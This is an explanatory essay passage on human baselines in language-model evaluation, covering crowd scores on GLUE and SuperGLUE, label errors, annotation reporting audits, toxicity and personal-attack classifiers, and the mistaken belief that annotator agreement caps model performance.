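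Neither Epoch AI nor Desai's team compared machine classifiers with human readers. Today's best detectors would surely beat untrained people, whose accuracy is still near 50% on text from much older models. It is unclear whether they would beat a vote of five experienced readers. Those readers' scores date from early 2025, and one reader's score had already fallen from 90% to 58% when the model changed from GPT-4o to o1-pro, so experience with one generation of chatbots may not carry over to the next.

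The detectors don't score as well in every language either. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) tested free, widely downloaded detectors on Kazakh. One flagged 81.4% of the human passages as AI-written, compared with the 50% expected from a coin flip, and tended to rank human text as more machine-like than machine text.

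## Crowd baselines on language-understanding benchmarks

The best-known human baselines in language research are probably the scores of crowd workers on GLUE (87.1) and SuperGLUE (89.8). Both are benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), and each score is an average over several English reading tasks. Models passed the GLUE baseline in June 2019 and the SuperGLUE baseline in December 2020, and both times the result depended on a single task.

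GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation, came out in April 2018 with nine tasks. In one, a system must infer that a president who has landed in Iraq for a seven-day visit is on an overseas visit. According to Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019), the best systems at first scored no more than 69 out of 100. Six months later, Google's BERT, a language model that researchers fine-tune for each task, scored 80.5. GLUE had no human score for comparison until February 2019.

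### Twenty practice questions and a vote of five

Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, got that human score from crowd workers. For each task, workers read short instructions and answered 20 practice questions, and could click a button to see the correct answers. They needed at least 65% right to continue, but this was a weak filter because they could change their answers after seeing the correct ones. Pay averaged $7.60 an hour for the practice and $17 for the main task.

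Five workers then judged each of 500 randomly chosen test items per task, or 145 for the smallest task, and the researchers used the majority vote as the human answer. One task had three possible labels, and about 2% of its items ended in a tie, which the researchers broke by choosing the more common label. For similarity ratings, they averaged the five numbers.

The table compares the results with BigBird, the paper's nickname for Microsoft's MT-DNN, the best system in May 2019. Where a task has two scores, the table shows their average. The grammar and similarity scores are correlations, so the 66.4 for grammar is not the percentage of sentences that people judged correctly.

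| Task | People | BigBird |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 66.4 | 65.4 |
| SST-2 (is the sentiment positive?) | 97.8 | 95.6 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 83.6 | 89.7 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 92.7 | 89.3 |
| QQP (are two questions the same?) | 70.0 | 81.2 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 92.4 | 87.7 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer the question?) | 91.2 | 95.8 |
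| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 93.6 | 85.1 |
| WNLI (what does the pronoun refer to?) | 95.9 | 65.1 |
| Average | 87.1 | 83.9 |
| Average without WNLI | 85.9 | 86.2 |

These scores combine the answers of five workers, so a single worker would probably have done worse. Nangia and Bowman still call their estimate conservative, because the workers had little practice. In an earlier study of the grammar task, a vote of five linguistics PhD students scored 71.3, about five points more than the crowd.

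People did worst against the model on QQP, which uses pairs of questions from Quora. BigBird had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, while the workers had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman also found it hard to write short instructions that matched the labels, so the model may have learned a convention that nobody could explain to the workers. The hotel-review classifier also had more labelled examples to learn from than the students did.

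To see how much the amount of training data mattered, the researchers retrained BERT on fewer examples. BERT beat people on QQP and MRPC when trained on all the data, but fell behind them on both when trained on 1,000 examples per task, which is still 50 times as many as the workers were given.

Nangia and Bowman also rescored the items on which all five workers agreed, and people's overall lead over BERT grew from 6.6 points to 10.2. They take this as a sign that vague instructions had lowered the workers' scores. They may be right, but selecting items on which people agree favours people, so the retraining is better evidence.

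### One task in nine

GLUE's overall score weights its nine tasks equally, regardless of test set size, so a nine-point gain on one task raises the overall score by one point. In May 2019, people led BigBird by 3.2 points overall. The 30.8-point gap on WNLI contributed 3.4 points, more than the entire lead. Averaged over the other eight tasks, the two were practically tied.

WNLI is easy for most people. In an example Microsoft gives, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence or, in a second version, because "they" advocated it, and the reader has to decide who "they" are in each. The task has only 634 training examples, and its designers tried to leave no statistical cues for a program to exploit. BigBird scored 65.1, exactly what a program gets by always giving the most common answer.

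Microsoft's researchers then developed a method specifically for WNLI, which raised the model's score on that task to 89.0. On June 6, 2019, its overall score reached 87.6, half a point above the human score. Without the WNLI gain, it would have been about 84.9. Roughly seven more wrong answers on WNLI would have erased the lead, and people still scored seven percentage points higher on that task. Microsoft called the result "a milestone toward the goal of understanding natural language".

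A month later another model had reached 88.4. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) judged that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress and released a harder benchmark with eight tasks. They weighted the tasks equally, as in GLUE, because they had no fair way to choose other weights.

### The task that decided SuperGLUE

Wang and colleagues took the human scores for four tasks from other papers and collected the rest on Mechanical Turk, where five workers voted on 100 random test items for each task. Only workers who scored at or above the median during practice could take part. People averaged 89.8, nearly 20 points more than the team's best BERT-based model.

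That lead lasted about a year and a half. On December 29, 2020, Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 89.9. By January 6, 2021, an ensemble (several copies of the model with their answers combined) had reached 90.3. The paper, *DeBERTa* (2020), gives the scores for each task.

| Task | People | DeBERTa ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 89.0 | 90.4 |
| CB (does the writer commit to a claim?) | 97.4 | 96.7 |
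| COPA (which cause or effect is likelier?) | 100 | 98.4 |
| MultiRC (questions with several right answers) | 66.9 | 76.0 |
| ReCoRD (fill in a missing name from a news story) | 91.5 | 94.3 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| WiC (does a word have the same sense twice?) | 80.0 | 77.5 |
| WSC (what does the pronoun refer to?) | 100 | 95.9 |
| Average | 89.8 | 90.3 |
| Average without MultiRC | 93.1 | 92.3 |

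People were ahead on five of the eight tasks, and without MultiRC they would have been ahead overall. Dropping the task where people did badly is no fairer than keeping it, and dropping WSC instead would have increased the model's lead to 1.2 points. But a result that can be reversed by removing one task is weak evidence about reading in general. The single DeBERTa model had an even smaller lead of 0.1 points, equivalent to about one of the 146 questions on WSC.

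Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI" but said the model was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) also warned that a higher average did not mean models had surpassed people on every task.

### Other ways to add up the tasks

The human rank also depends on how task scores are combined. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) treated each GLUE task as a voter that ranks the systems, and tried several election rules. These rules moved people up by as many as 13 places among the 30 entries. People came second under a rule that counts only first places, because they were the best at several tasks. A plain average ranks them lower because it also counts how far behind they were on tasks such as QQP.

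*How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (Shavrina and Malykh, 2021) went further and ranked people first on both benchmarks. It replaced the plain average with averages that low scores pull down more, such as the geometric mean (for eight scores, the eighth root of their product).

On SuperGLUE, however, people rank first because Shavrina and Malykh also counted two diagnostic tests that the official score leaves out, not because they used the geometric mean. People did better than DeBERTa on both tests, and with those included, they also lead by the plain average, 89.4 to 88.3. On the official eight tasks alone, DeBERTa leads even by the geometric mean, 89.9 to 89.1.

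### Bad labels and uneven comparisons

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined how the human scores were produced for SuperGLUE, a benchmark for natural language understanding (NLU). By then, the human baseline ranked eighth on the SuperGLUE leaderboard and 23rd on GLUE's.

Some of the reference labels are plainly wrong. According to one BoolQ passage, shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the reference answer is that it is bad to wash your hair with it. In a MultiRC question about what affects an object's motion, "Mass of the object" is labeled correct and "The object's mass" is labeled incorrect. Another MultiRC passage states that an art collector died at 81. "At the age of 81" and "80 years old" are labeled correct, but "81" is labeled incorrect.

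Mistakes like these matter a lot on MultiRC, because half of the score depends on getting every option for a question right. A careful reader can be marked wrong on a whole question because of one bad label. People got 51.9% of questions entirely right, and the DeBERTa ensemble got 63.7%. Random errors would lower a model's score just as much, but a model can learn errors that follow a pattern in the training data. It is unknown how much of the nine-point gap in overall score this explains, because Declerck and colleagues collected examples without estimating an error rate. Some of their examples are also debatable, such as whether there is a difference between doves and pigeons.

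Their most prominent complaint is that people and models answered different sets of questions. Models took the full test, while people took 3% of it on BoolQ and about a fifth on WiC. A random sample favours neither side, so the main problem is that a small one is imprecise. With 100 questions, the human score of 89.0 on BoolQ has a margin of error of about six points, and the model led by 1.4. The BoolQ and WiC samples alone add about one point of uncertainty either way to the human average of 89.8, more than either of DeBERTa's leads.

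The human score for MultiRC comes from an earlier release of the test, which contained only some of the questions that models had to answer. There is no evidence that those questions were a random sample.

The human average also combines individual and group scores. Most of the tasks use a majority vote, but the 80.0 on WiC is the average of four people scored separately, and a vote might well have raised it. The four were not lexicographers and had no list of word senses to consult.

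Pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on ReCoRD to $23.75 on the tasks that Wang's team ran, and the rate for MultiRC is unknown. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay lowered some of the scores, but they have no direct evidence. People did slightly better on ReCoRD than on the well-paid BoolQ, although the tasks are too different for this comparison to show much about the effect of pay. Papers also often omit how many annotators took part, where they came from and what instructions they received.

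A model can also match or beat people by exploiting patterns in the test, which a human score would not reveal. Quanta Magazine describes a test of reasoning about arguments on which BERT scored 77, while untrained people average 80. Researchers in Taiwan then noticed that choosing the answer containing "not" was right 61% of the time. When they removed such patterns, BERT's score fell to 53, about the level of guessing.

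Declerck and colleagues conclude that the claims of superhuman performance had no real support. They add that their evidence does not show that people were still better. They ask researchers to publish each annotator's individual answers so that others can work out the score of a typical person, the best person or a vote, whereas *Human vs. Muppet* reports only the score of the vote.

### Reviews of more than a hundred baselines

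Designers of newer benchmarks could have learned from GLUE and SuperGLUE. In *Position*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) scored 115 human baselines from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots, against a checklist they drew up from research on measurement and AI evaluation. An earlier workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines*, covered 113. The checklist covers how to design and carry out a human baseline and what to report, and the team also intends it for researchers planning new studies.

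They conclude that most of the comparisons aren't very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, and many gave people and models tasks that were in effect different. These studies cover a later generation of models, but their faults are much the same as those Declerck's team found in SuperGLUE.

Benchmarks that use images are no better documented. Kang and colleagues reviewed the reports for 101 of them and found a human baseline in 49. Of these, 47 gave a score, one stated a time limit for participants, and one gave the screen resolution. Yet viewing conditions made a large difference in Kang's experiment.

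### Whether reporting has improved

For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 conference papers, covering language research as a whole from 2018 to 2025.

| Detail | Share of tasks that report it |
|---|---|
| How the annotators were recruited | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
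| Annotation guidelines | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

Papers usually report that crowd workers labelled the data and how many items they labelled, but rarely whether those workers were trained. The true reporting rates may be even lower, because the team searched for papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract, and those papers probably describe it more fully than most.

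The average share of relevant details that papers report rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022 the main conferences in the field introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotators. Reporting rose a little that year and has grown more slowly since. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no evidence that the checklist had a substantial immediate effect, and suggest that it may have formalized habits that were already spreading.

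Throughout the period, papers that used people to judge a model's output reported less than papers that used them to build a data set. Human baselines were too rare in the sample to track separately, so the audit can't show whether they have improved. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues read 284 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which people judged long machine-written texts, and analysed about 1,800 more with the help of a language model. They too found that important details were often missing.

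The 2026 audit includes a human baseline, and whether Gemini matches it depends on the measure. Two people extracting the same details from a paper agreed 79.2% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement (alpha) of 0.585. Gemini agreed with individual people less often, 74.8% of the time, but with a slightly higher alpha of 0.602. The audit's headline comparison uses labels that the team had settled by discussion, against which Gemini scored 79.9% agreement and an alpha of 0.606.

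### What a better baseline costs

One objection to these demands is that many studies can't afford them. Kunilovskaya's team put the cost of hand-labelling 41 papers at about €6,300 in staff time. At that rate, reading all 1,995 papers their search found would have cost around €300,000, compared with €8,300 using Gemini. The better training and higher pay that Declerck recommends would make human baselines even more expensive.

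However, researchers could do much of what the critics ask with little effort. They already know how many people they hired, what they paid them and what the instructions said, and they could report this and publish the individual answers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, asks for the number of people, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Studies without a human baseline must explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another comparison, such as experts' judgement or the scores of earlier models.

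The cost of more items and annotators is hard to avoid, because halving the margin of error takes about four times as many items. How much precision a study needs depends on the claim it makes. A hundred items per task were plenty to show that people were far ahead of BERT on SuperGLUE in 2019, when the gap was nearly 20 points, but far too few to show that DeBERTa had overtaken people by a tenth of a point.

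## Personal attacks in Wikipedia comments

Wulczyn and colleagues had no record of which Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, so they used crowd workers for both the reference labels and the human baseline. Unlike the GLUE and SuperGLUE baselines, theirs includes scores for groups of several sizes, which shows how many people it takes to match the model.

### How the workers labelled comments

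Wulczyn worked at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and his co-authors worked at Jigsaw, a unit of Google. They collected comments posted on English Wikipedia's discussion pages from 2004 to 2015. In a random sample of 37,611 comments, only 0.9% were rated as attacks by most workers. To give the classifier more examples of attacks, the team added 78,126 comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. Among these, the rate was 16.9%.

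At least ten workers from the website CrowdFlower labelled each comment. After a short entry test, about 10% of the questions they answered were test questions with known answers. The workers' chance-corrected agreement (alpha) was 0.45, similar to that in other crowdsourced studies of toxic behaviour online.

The workers answered the question "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" The team had tried several wordings on 1,000 comments and kept the one that produced the most agreement. That wording makes the labels more consistent, but it isn't necessarily the closest to Wikipedia's own policy.

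### Workers against workers

Half of the 8,000 comments in the human baseline came from the random sample and half from blocked users. Twenty workers labeled each comment. Ten of their labels served as the reference, and the team averaged the answers of one to ten of the other workers. If two out of three saw an attack, the group's score for that comment was 0.67. The team repeated this 25 times with new random splits and averaged the results.

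No worker had labelled every comment, so a "group of three" is a different three people for each comment.

The team used two measures. One was AUC, which was also used for the defendants' risk scores. Here, a comment counted as an attack if a majority of the ten reference workers called it one. The other was Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the comments by the share of reference workers who saw an attack, ranks them again by the predicted score, and measures how similar the two rankings are. A score of 100 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. If a model ranks a comment that six of ten workers called an attack above one that nine did, this lowers its rank correlation but not its AUC, because both comments count as attacks.

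| | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One worker | 88.54 | 53.58 |
| Three workers | 95.49 | 64.75 |
| Five workers | 97.13 | 68.27 |
| Seven workers | 97.81 | 69.86 |
| Ten workers | 98.53 | 71.11 |
| Model | 97.19 | 66.02 |

Wulczyn and colleagues conclude that running the model on every comment is as good as having three people label each one. Three is the largest group they tested that the model outscored on both measures. On AUC, the model tied with five workers, since the gap of 0.06 is well within the margin of error. On rank correlation, it falls between three and five. Three is therefore a cautious figure, and someone who only wanted to separate attacks from other comments could reasonably say five.

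The model's rank correlation depends heavily on how the team trained it. In earlier tests, the correlation was about 59 for models trained on majority votes and 67 or 68 for models trained on the share of workers who saw an attack. This change in training labels raised the AUC much less.

A single worker is also at a disadvantage on both measures, because they can only answer yes or no, while the model can give any score between 0 and 1. Under the assumptions behind d′, the measure used for the hotel reviews, a worker whose yes-or-no answers give an AUC of 88.5 would reach at least 95 if they said how sure they were. Nobody tested this, but it suggests that three workers beat one partly because their average can take four values instead of two.

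### Why a third of the flags were wrong

An AUC of 97 sounds almost perfect, yet on random comments the classifier had a precision of only 0.63. Recall was also 0.63, and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.34% of harmless comments. In 100,000 random comments, of which about 900 are attacks, these rates would give roughly the following result:

| | Attacks | Harmless comments |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 567 | 337 |
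| Not flagged | 333 | 98,763 |

AUC does not reflect how rare attacks are. Wikipedia has about 110 harmless comments for every attack, so even a low false-alarm rate produces hundreds of false alarms. In the 8,000 comments used for the human baseline, roughly 9% of which were attacks, the same error rates would give a precision of about 95%. The real figure was probably lower, because harmless comments by blocked users are more likely to sound hostile.

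There is no human score to compare with the 0.63, and a single worker might do worse. A worker who caught 79% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of harmless comments would have an AUC of 88.5, like the average worker here, but only 26% of that worker's flags on random comments would be right.

A "false alarm" here also means only that most of the reference workers saw no attack. Four out of ten may have seen one.

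### Scoring against one person at a time

*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) challenges using a majority vote as the reference. Suppose 90% of people think one post breaks a forum's rules and 60% think another does. If there is a correct answer that doesn't depend on people's opinions, both posts may break the rules, and the second violation is just harder to see. If the rules mean whatever the community takes them to mean, the second post is less of a violation, and removing it goes against the judgement of 40% of people.

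When there is no correct answer, the paper recommends scoring a classifier against one randomly chosen person at a time and averaging the results. This estimates how often people would agree with the classifier. A majority vote exaggerates the more common opinion. If each comment would be called an attack by 60% of people, a classifier that flags every comment agrees with 60% of individuals, but with 65% of majority votes among three people and almost every majority vote in a large group.

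Scoring classifiers against a majority vote can even rank the worse of two first. Suppose that 90% of people see an attack in each of 35% of the comments, and 30% see one in each of the rest. A program that flags everything agrees with a randomly chosen person 51% of the time, and one that flags nothing agrees 49%. Against a majority vote of three people, the scores are 48% and 52%, so the order reverses.

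This argument assumes that people's labels express what they really think. A careless label counts as much as a considered one, and the paper acknowledges that such noise can bias the score. The argument also does not apply to questions with a true answer. For those, no size of voting group is always best, and the paper recommends getting the true answers, at least for a sample.

### How many people a classifier is worth

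The same paper proposes a measure called rater equivalence, named survey equivalence in an earlier version. It is the smallest number of people whose combined labels predict another person's label as well as the classifier does. A value of 1.96 means the classifier predicts as well as labels from two people on 96% of the items and one person on the rest.

The result depends on how one combines people's labels. Using the share of yes answers as a probability works badly for small groups, because a single yes becomes a prediction of 100%. The paper's method instead uses the labels on other items. If another yes followed two yes answers and a no 90% of the time, it predicts 90%. Predictions are scored by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Given enough data, no other way of combining anonymous labels scores better on average, so the comparison doesn't favour the classifier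 by understating how well the human group can do.

| Classifier | Worth how many people |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia attacks, original scores | 4.24 |
| Wikipedia attacks, recalibrated scores | 7.63 |
| Credibility of news events | 0.48 |
| Reddit votes as a guide to which image people prefer | 2.39 |
| The same Reddit votes, against a simple share of people's answers | 11.41 |

Recalibration adjusts the Wikipedia classifier's scores to match how often people see an attack. It hardly changes the ranking of the comments, but it raises the classifier's value from about four people to almost eight. The uncertainty is large because an extra person adds little to a group of that size, so a small change in the classifier's measured performance corresponds to several people.

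The paper gives two reasons why 7.63 is higher than the original "three". It scored against one person instead of a vote of ten, and it used 2,000 comments drawn at random from the released data, whereas half of the original 8,000 came from blocked users. The second reason is doubtful. Comments from blocked users make up about two thirds of everything the original team labelled, so a random draw from the release may contain more of them than the original 8,000 did. The scoring rule also changed. The two numbers therefore measure different things, and neither is a correction of the other.

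The news classifier shows why a human comparison is useful. Its published precision and recall, both between 50% and 75%, make its value hard to judge. The classifier was less useful than asking one person about half of the events and assuming the most common answer for the rest.

The Reddit result shows how much a weak human baseline can inflate a score. Most of the images had hundreds or thousands of votes, yet those votes predicted a person's preference less well than the answers of three people did. When the researchers combined people's answers badly, the same votes seemed to predict it better than the answers of eleven people.

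### Separating slips from opinions

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) also score classifiers against individual annotators, but they first try to remove answers that the annotators didn't mean. Their main example is a later Jigsaw collection of 1.8 million online comments, each rated as toxic or not by four to ten people.

The collection includes 100,696 repeat ratings, where someone rated the same comment again. If p is the chance that an answer differs from the one a person would usually give, the chance r that two answers differ is:

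r = 2p(1 − p), so p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

On comments that between 55% and 60% of people called toxic, the same person's repeat answers differed 29.1% of the time, which makes p, the chance that an answer is a slip, about 0.176. If 60% of people called a comment toxic, correcting for these slips gives a share of (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%. Most of the disagreement remains, so about a third of people would object if a site removed this comment.

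The team tested a typical model from a public competition and an ideal classifier that always gives the majority's answer.

| | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real model, against majority votes | 0.973 | 0.527 | 0.827 |
| Real model, against individuals | 0.726 | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| Ideal classifier, against majority votes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal classifier, against individuals | 0.734 | 0.774 | 0.494 |

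The ideal classifier's recall of 0.494 means that about half of individual "toxic" judgements were about comments that most people did not consider toxic. A site that follows the majority will leave those comments up, no matter how good its classifier is.

The real model's AUC is almost as high as the ideal classifier's, so most of the model's drop from 0.973 comes from disagreement among people. Its precision is much lower than the ideal classifier's, so it still has room to improve. The ideal AUC is a limit only for yes-or-no decisions. A program that scored each comment by the true share of people who find it toxic would rank comments better and so have a higher AUC.

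These corrected figures depend on how well the method identifies slips. When the team estimated slips from patterns in people's ratings instead of from repeat answers, the ideal classifier's AUC rose to 0.806. With no correction it was 0.697. The team also tested the method on 2,662 cases where someone had rated the same comment at least three times, because repeated ratings show a person's usual answer more reliably. The correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy.

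On less contentious tasks, disagreement among annotators matters much less. The ideal classifier matched 99.7% of individual labels for word senses and 91.1% for objects in photographs.

A toxicity classifier with an AUC of 0.726 looks poor, while an attack classifier with a rater equivalence of 7.63 looks excellent. The two results come from different data and models, but they also rest on different comparisons. Rater equivalence compares the classifier with people doing the same task, and people are also bad at predicting one another's judgments. Gordon and colleagues did not compare the toxicity classifier with human predictors, so their result shows how often people would disagree with the model, but not whether a human moderator would do better.

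### Whose idea of an attack?

None of these methods can show whether Wikipedia's editors share the crowd's idea of an attack. In the Wikipedia study, only 11.3% of the comments that the classifier flagged in 2015 led to a warning or a block within a week (17.9% after adjusting for false alarms). Wulczyn and colleagues conclude that moderators fail to act on most attacks. That is plausible, but moderators may also have read some of these comments and decided they were not attacks. The crowd's labels can't distinguish between these explanations.

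Adding crowd workers doesn't help if they differ from the people whose judgments matter. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) cites a study in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about hate speech.

They also point out that majority votes can be inconsistent, because one group may find a phrase offensive in one comment while another group accepts the same phrase elsewhere. This could easily happen on Wikipedia, where a different ten workers might judge each comment. They propose a model that predicts each annotator's answer separately. In seven tasks, it did as well as or better than a model trained on majority votes. It also preserves the annotators' disagreements, although it still can't represent people who weren't asked.

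Labels from the site's own moderators would probably follow its rules more closely, but moderators would not always agree either. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a popular Reddit forum where moderators disagreed with one another about 29% of removed posts.

### An expert checks the crowd

Unlike the Wikipedia study, the TikTok study, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, had an outside expert check the crowd's labels. Workers judged whether comments under German political parties' videos were hostile to immigrants. Three or six workers labelled each of the 1,200 reference comments, and the expert relabelled 120 of them without seeing the workers' answers.

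| | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and crowd majority | 88.3% | 0.73 |
| Expert and individual workers | 84.6% | 0.65 |
| Workers with one another | 80.0% | 0.47 |

The expert agreed more with the majority (0.73) than with individual workers (0.65), as expected if voting removes some individual mistakes. The workers' agreement with each other (0.47) is more fairly compared with 0.65 than with 0.73, because neither 0.47 nor 0.65 involves a vote. Even these two figures come from different sets of comments, since the workers' figure covers all 1,200 and the expert's covers only 120, among which hostile comments were more common. In plain agreement, the expert's lead is less than five points.

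The majority label was much more reliable when the crowd was unanimous. The expert agreed with 96.3% of unanimous labels and 71.8% of the others, which made up about a third of the sample.

An outside expert can also help when the crowd and a model disagree. The language model Qwen3.5 labelled more comments as hostile than the crowd did, which could mean that the model was too strict or the crowd too lenient. The expert disagreed with Qwen3.5 on 29 of the 120 comments, and in 26 of those cases only the model labelled the comment hostile. In the notes, the expert described some of these as criticism of immigration policy without contempt for immigrants. This is good evidence that the model was too strict by the study's definition, although another expert might set a different threshold for hostility.

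Some disagreement came from the question the workers were asked. In an early trial, ten workers decided whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.175. The researchers then asked two questions instead, whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. New workers answering these questions had an alpha between 0.43 and 0.49.

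The workers applied different standards. One labelled 65% of the comments about welfare and economic competition as anti-immigrant, while the other five each labelled between 18% and 33%.

The study's main purpose was to test whether a language model could replace workers as a source of training labels. With 3,800 training comments, classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did about as well as those trained on workers' labels in three of four comparisons, and better in the fourth. Each of these comments had only one worker's label, so the comparison was between the model and individual workers.

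GPT-5.2 could label the whole collection of about 26,000 comments for $28, compared with $316 for the 3,800 human labels. Classifiers trained on this larger set scored higher in three of the four comparisons, by 0.024 to 0.045 in macro-F1. The reference was still the majority vote of the six workers, so GPT-5.2 replaced people only as a source of training labels. All six workers lived in Germany, five identified as White, and the researchers had not screened them for political views.

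## Estimating accuracy when the right answers are unknown

Many researchers treat the agreement between human annotators as the highest score a model can reach. They reason that if two people give the same label only 80% of the time, a model can't be expected to do better. An early version of this idea appears in Ngai and Yarowsky's *Rule Writing or Annotation*. They asked seven computer science students with no training in linguistics to mark the simple noun phrases in newspaper sentences, and compared their labels on 100 test sentences with the reference labels. The students' F1 scores ranged from 83.9 to 92.9. Ngai and Yarowsky call these scores "an upper bound on the performance of any system trained on their data".

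Systems trained on a student's labels scored close to that student. But the learning program's best published score was 92.0 even when trained on the reference labels, so it had little chance of beating the two best students. If a student's mistakes are random, a program that learns the general pattern from many labels can avoid repeating them.

In 2017, Boguslav and Cohen searched for the origin of the belief that agreement between annotators sets an upper limit on machine performance. Their paper, *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quotes six papers that state the belief, but neither they nor a professional search service found a source that establishes it. They found 20 systems that scored higher than the annotators' agreement, including one that detected lies in real trials, where the annotators' kappa was no higher than 0.20. The belief is still common,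 and O'Connor's lecture slides from 2025 call it "the conventional view".

### A cap on the score or on the accuracy

Suppose that 10% of the reference labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong. A perfect model disagrees with all of the wrong labels, so it scores 90% even though its true accuracy is 100%.

In *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992) described this kind of cap as a limit on "our ability to measure performance" and found that it depends heavily on the task. In one experiment they discuss, nine people sorted sentences by the sense of a word and agreed only 68% of the time. A program that always picks the most common sense is right about 75% of the time on ambiguous words, so labels that unreliable could hardly show that another program was better. When Gale's team asked five judges whether two passages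 used a word in the same sense, the judges matched the majority 96.8% of the time.

For a model that makes mistakes, the measured score mixes the model's errors with the labels' errors. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the relation:

measured score = s × true accuracy + f × (1 − true accuracy)

Here s is the chance that a correct answer matches the reference, and f is the chance that a wrong answer does. With 10% of labels wrong at random, s is 0.9 and f is 0.1. A model that is right 90% of the time then scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Someone who knows s and f can recover the true accuracy as (0.82 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.9.

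The calculation changes if the model makes the same mistakes as the labels. A model that repeats every wrong label scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 90%. For this model, s and f are both 1, so working backwards means dividing by zero. The cap on the measured score therefore applies only to models that don't copy the labels' errors.

*ALIVE* (2026) proves a weaker result that holds for any pattern of mistakes. Only items with a wrong reference label can be scored wrongly, so the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by at most the share of wrong labels. If a classifier scores 82% against labels that are 10% wrong, its true accuracy is between 72% and 92%. Using this bound still requires finding out how many labels are wrong.

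One way to estimate the accuracy of labels is to check a sample of them. For *TamilEOT* (2026), a collection of Tamil telephone speech labelled for whether the speaker has finished a turn, one listener checked 197 clips, which gave an estimated label accuracy of 97.1%. A model that scored much higher would have to agree with the labellers' errors. The best model scored 86.1%, so label errors weren't what limited its score. The listener was also wrong about three of the clips, so the 97.1% is approximate.

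### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

A model can also agree with annotators more often than they agree with each other, without copying anyone's errors. Both annotators' mistakes lower their agreement with each other. The two annotators in the earlier kappa example were each right 90% of the time but agreed on only 82% of items. A perfect model would agree with each of them on 90%.

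Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, tested this with simulated annotators. Each item was a single number, and annotators were more likely to say yes to higher numbers. Two annotators each labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and the researchers trained a logistic regression on the combined labels. Both annotators and the model then labelled 100 test items. The researchers repeated the simulation 100 times.

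| | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two annotators | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Between the model and each annotator, average | 0.67 | 0.35 |

The model did better because it always gave the more common answer. If people say yes to an item 70% of the time, two people agree on it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58), but a model that always says yes agrees with a person 70% of the time.

In a second experiment, Richie and colleagues made the set-up less favourable to the model. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying yes, made them more consistent, hid some relevant information from the model and made the model's answers partly random. The model still beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of 54 combinations. In all eight exceptions, the model lacked information that the annotators had, and in seven of them its answers were also partly random. Different thresholds helped the model,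 because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other.

These simulations have no right answers, so they can't measure true accuracy. They show that agreement between annotators doesn't cap even the measured score. Agreement does help predict the score, with a correlation of 0.48 across the runs of the first experiment, which may be one reason people mistook agreement for a ceiling. Richie and colleagues also point out that most models used to be too weak to reach this supposed ceiling, and that believing in it makes a model look better than it is.

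This mistake can lead to unnecessary work. One team reportedly collected a new set of word-similarity ratings because models had reached the human agreement rate on the existing ones, and the team thought this meant those ratings could no longer show improvement.

Similar results hold for ratings on a scale. *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?* (2026) treats the agreement between two human markers as a cautious reference point rather than a ceiling. It also warns that if markers share a bias, even an ideal model may score below the calculated ceiling. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the highest correlation a perfect predictor could have with people's ratings, and shows that the square of this correlation estimates the correlation between two rounds of ratings. If two rounds correlate at 0.64, a perfect predictor could reach about 0.80.

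### Bounds on people and on the model

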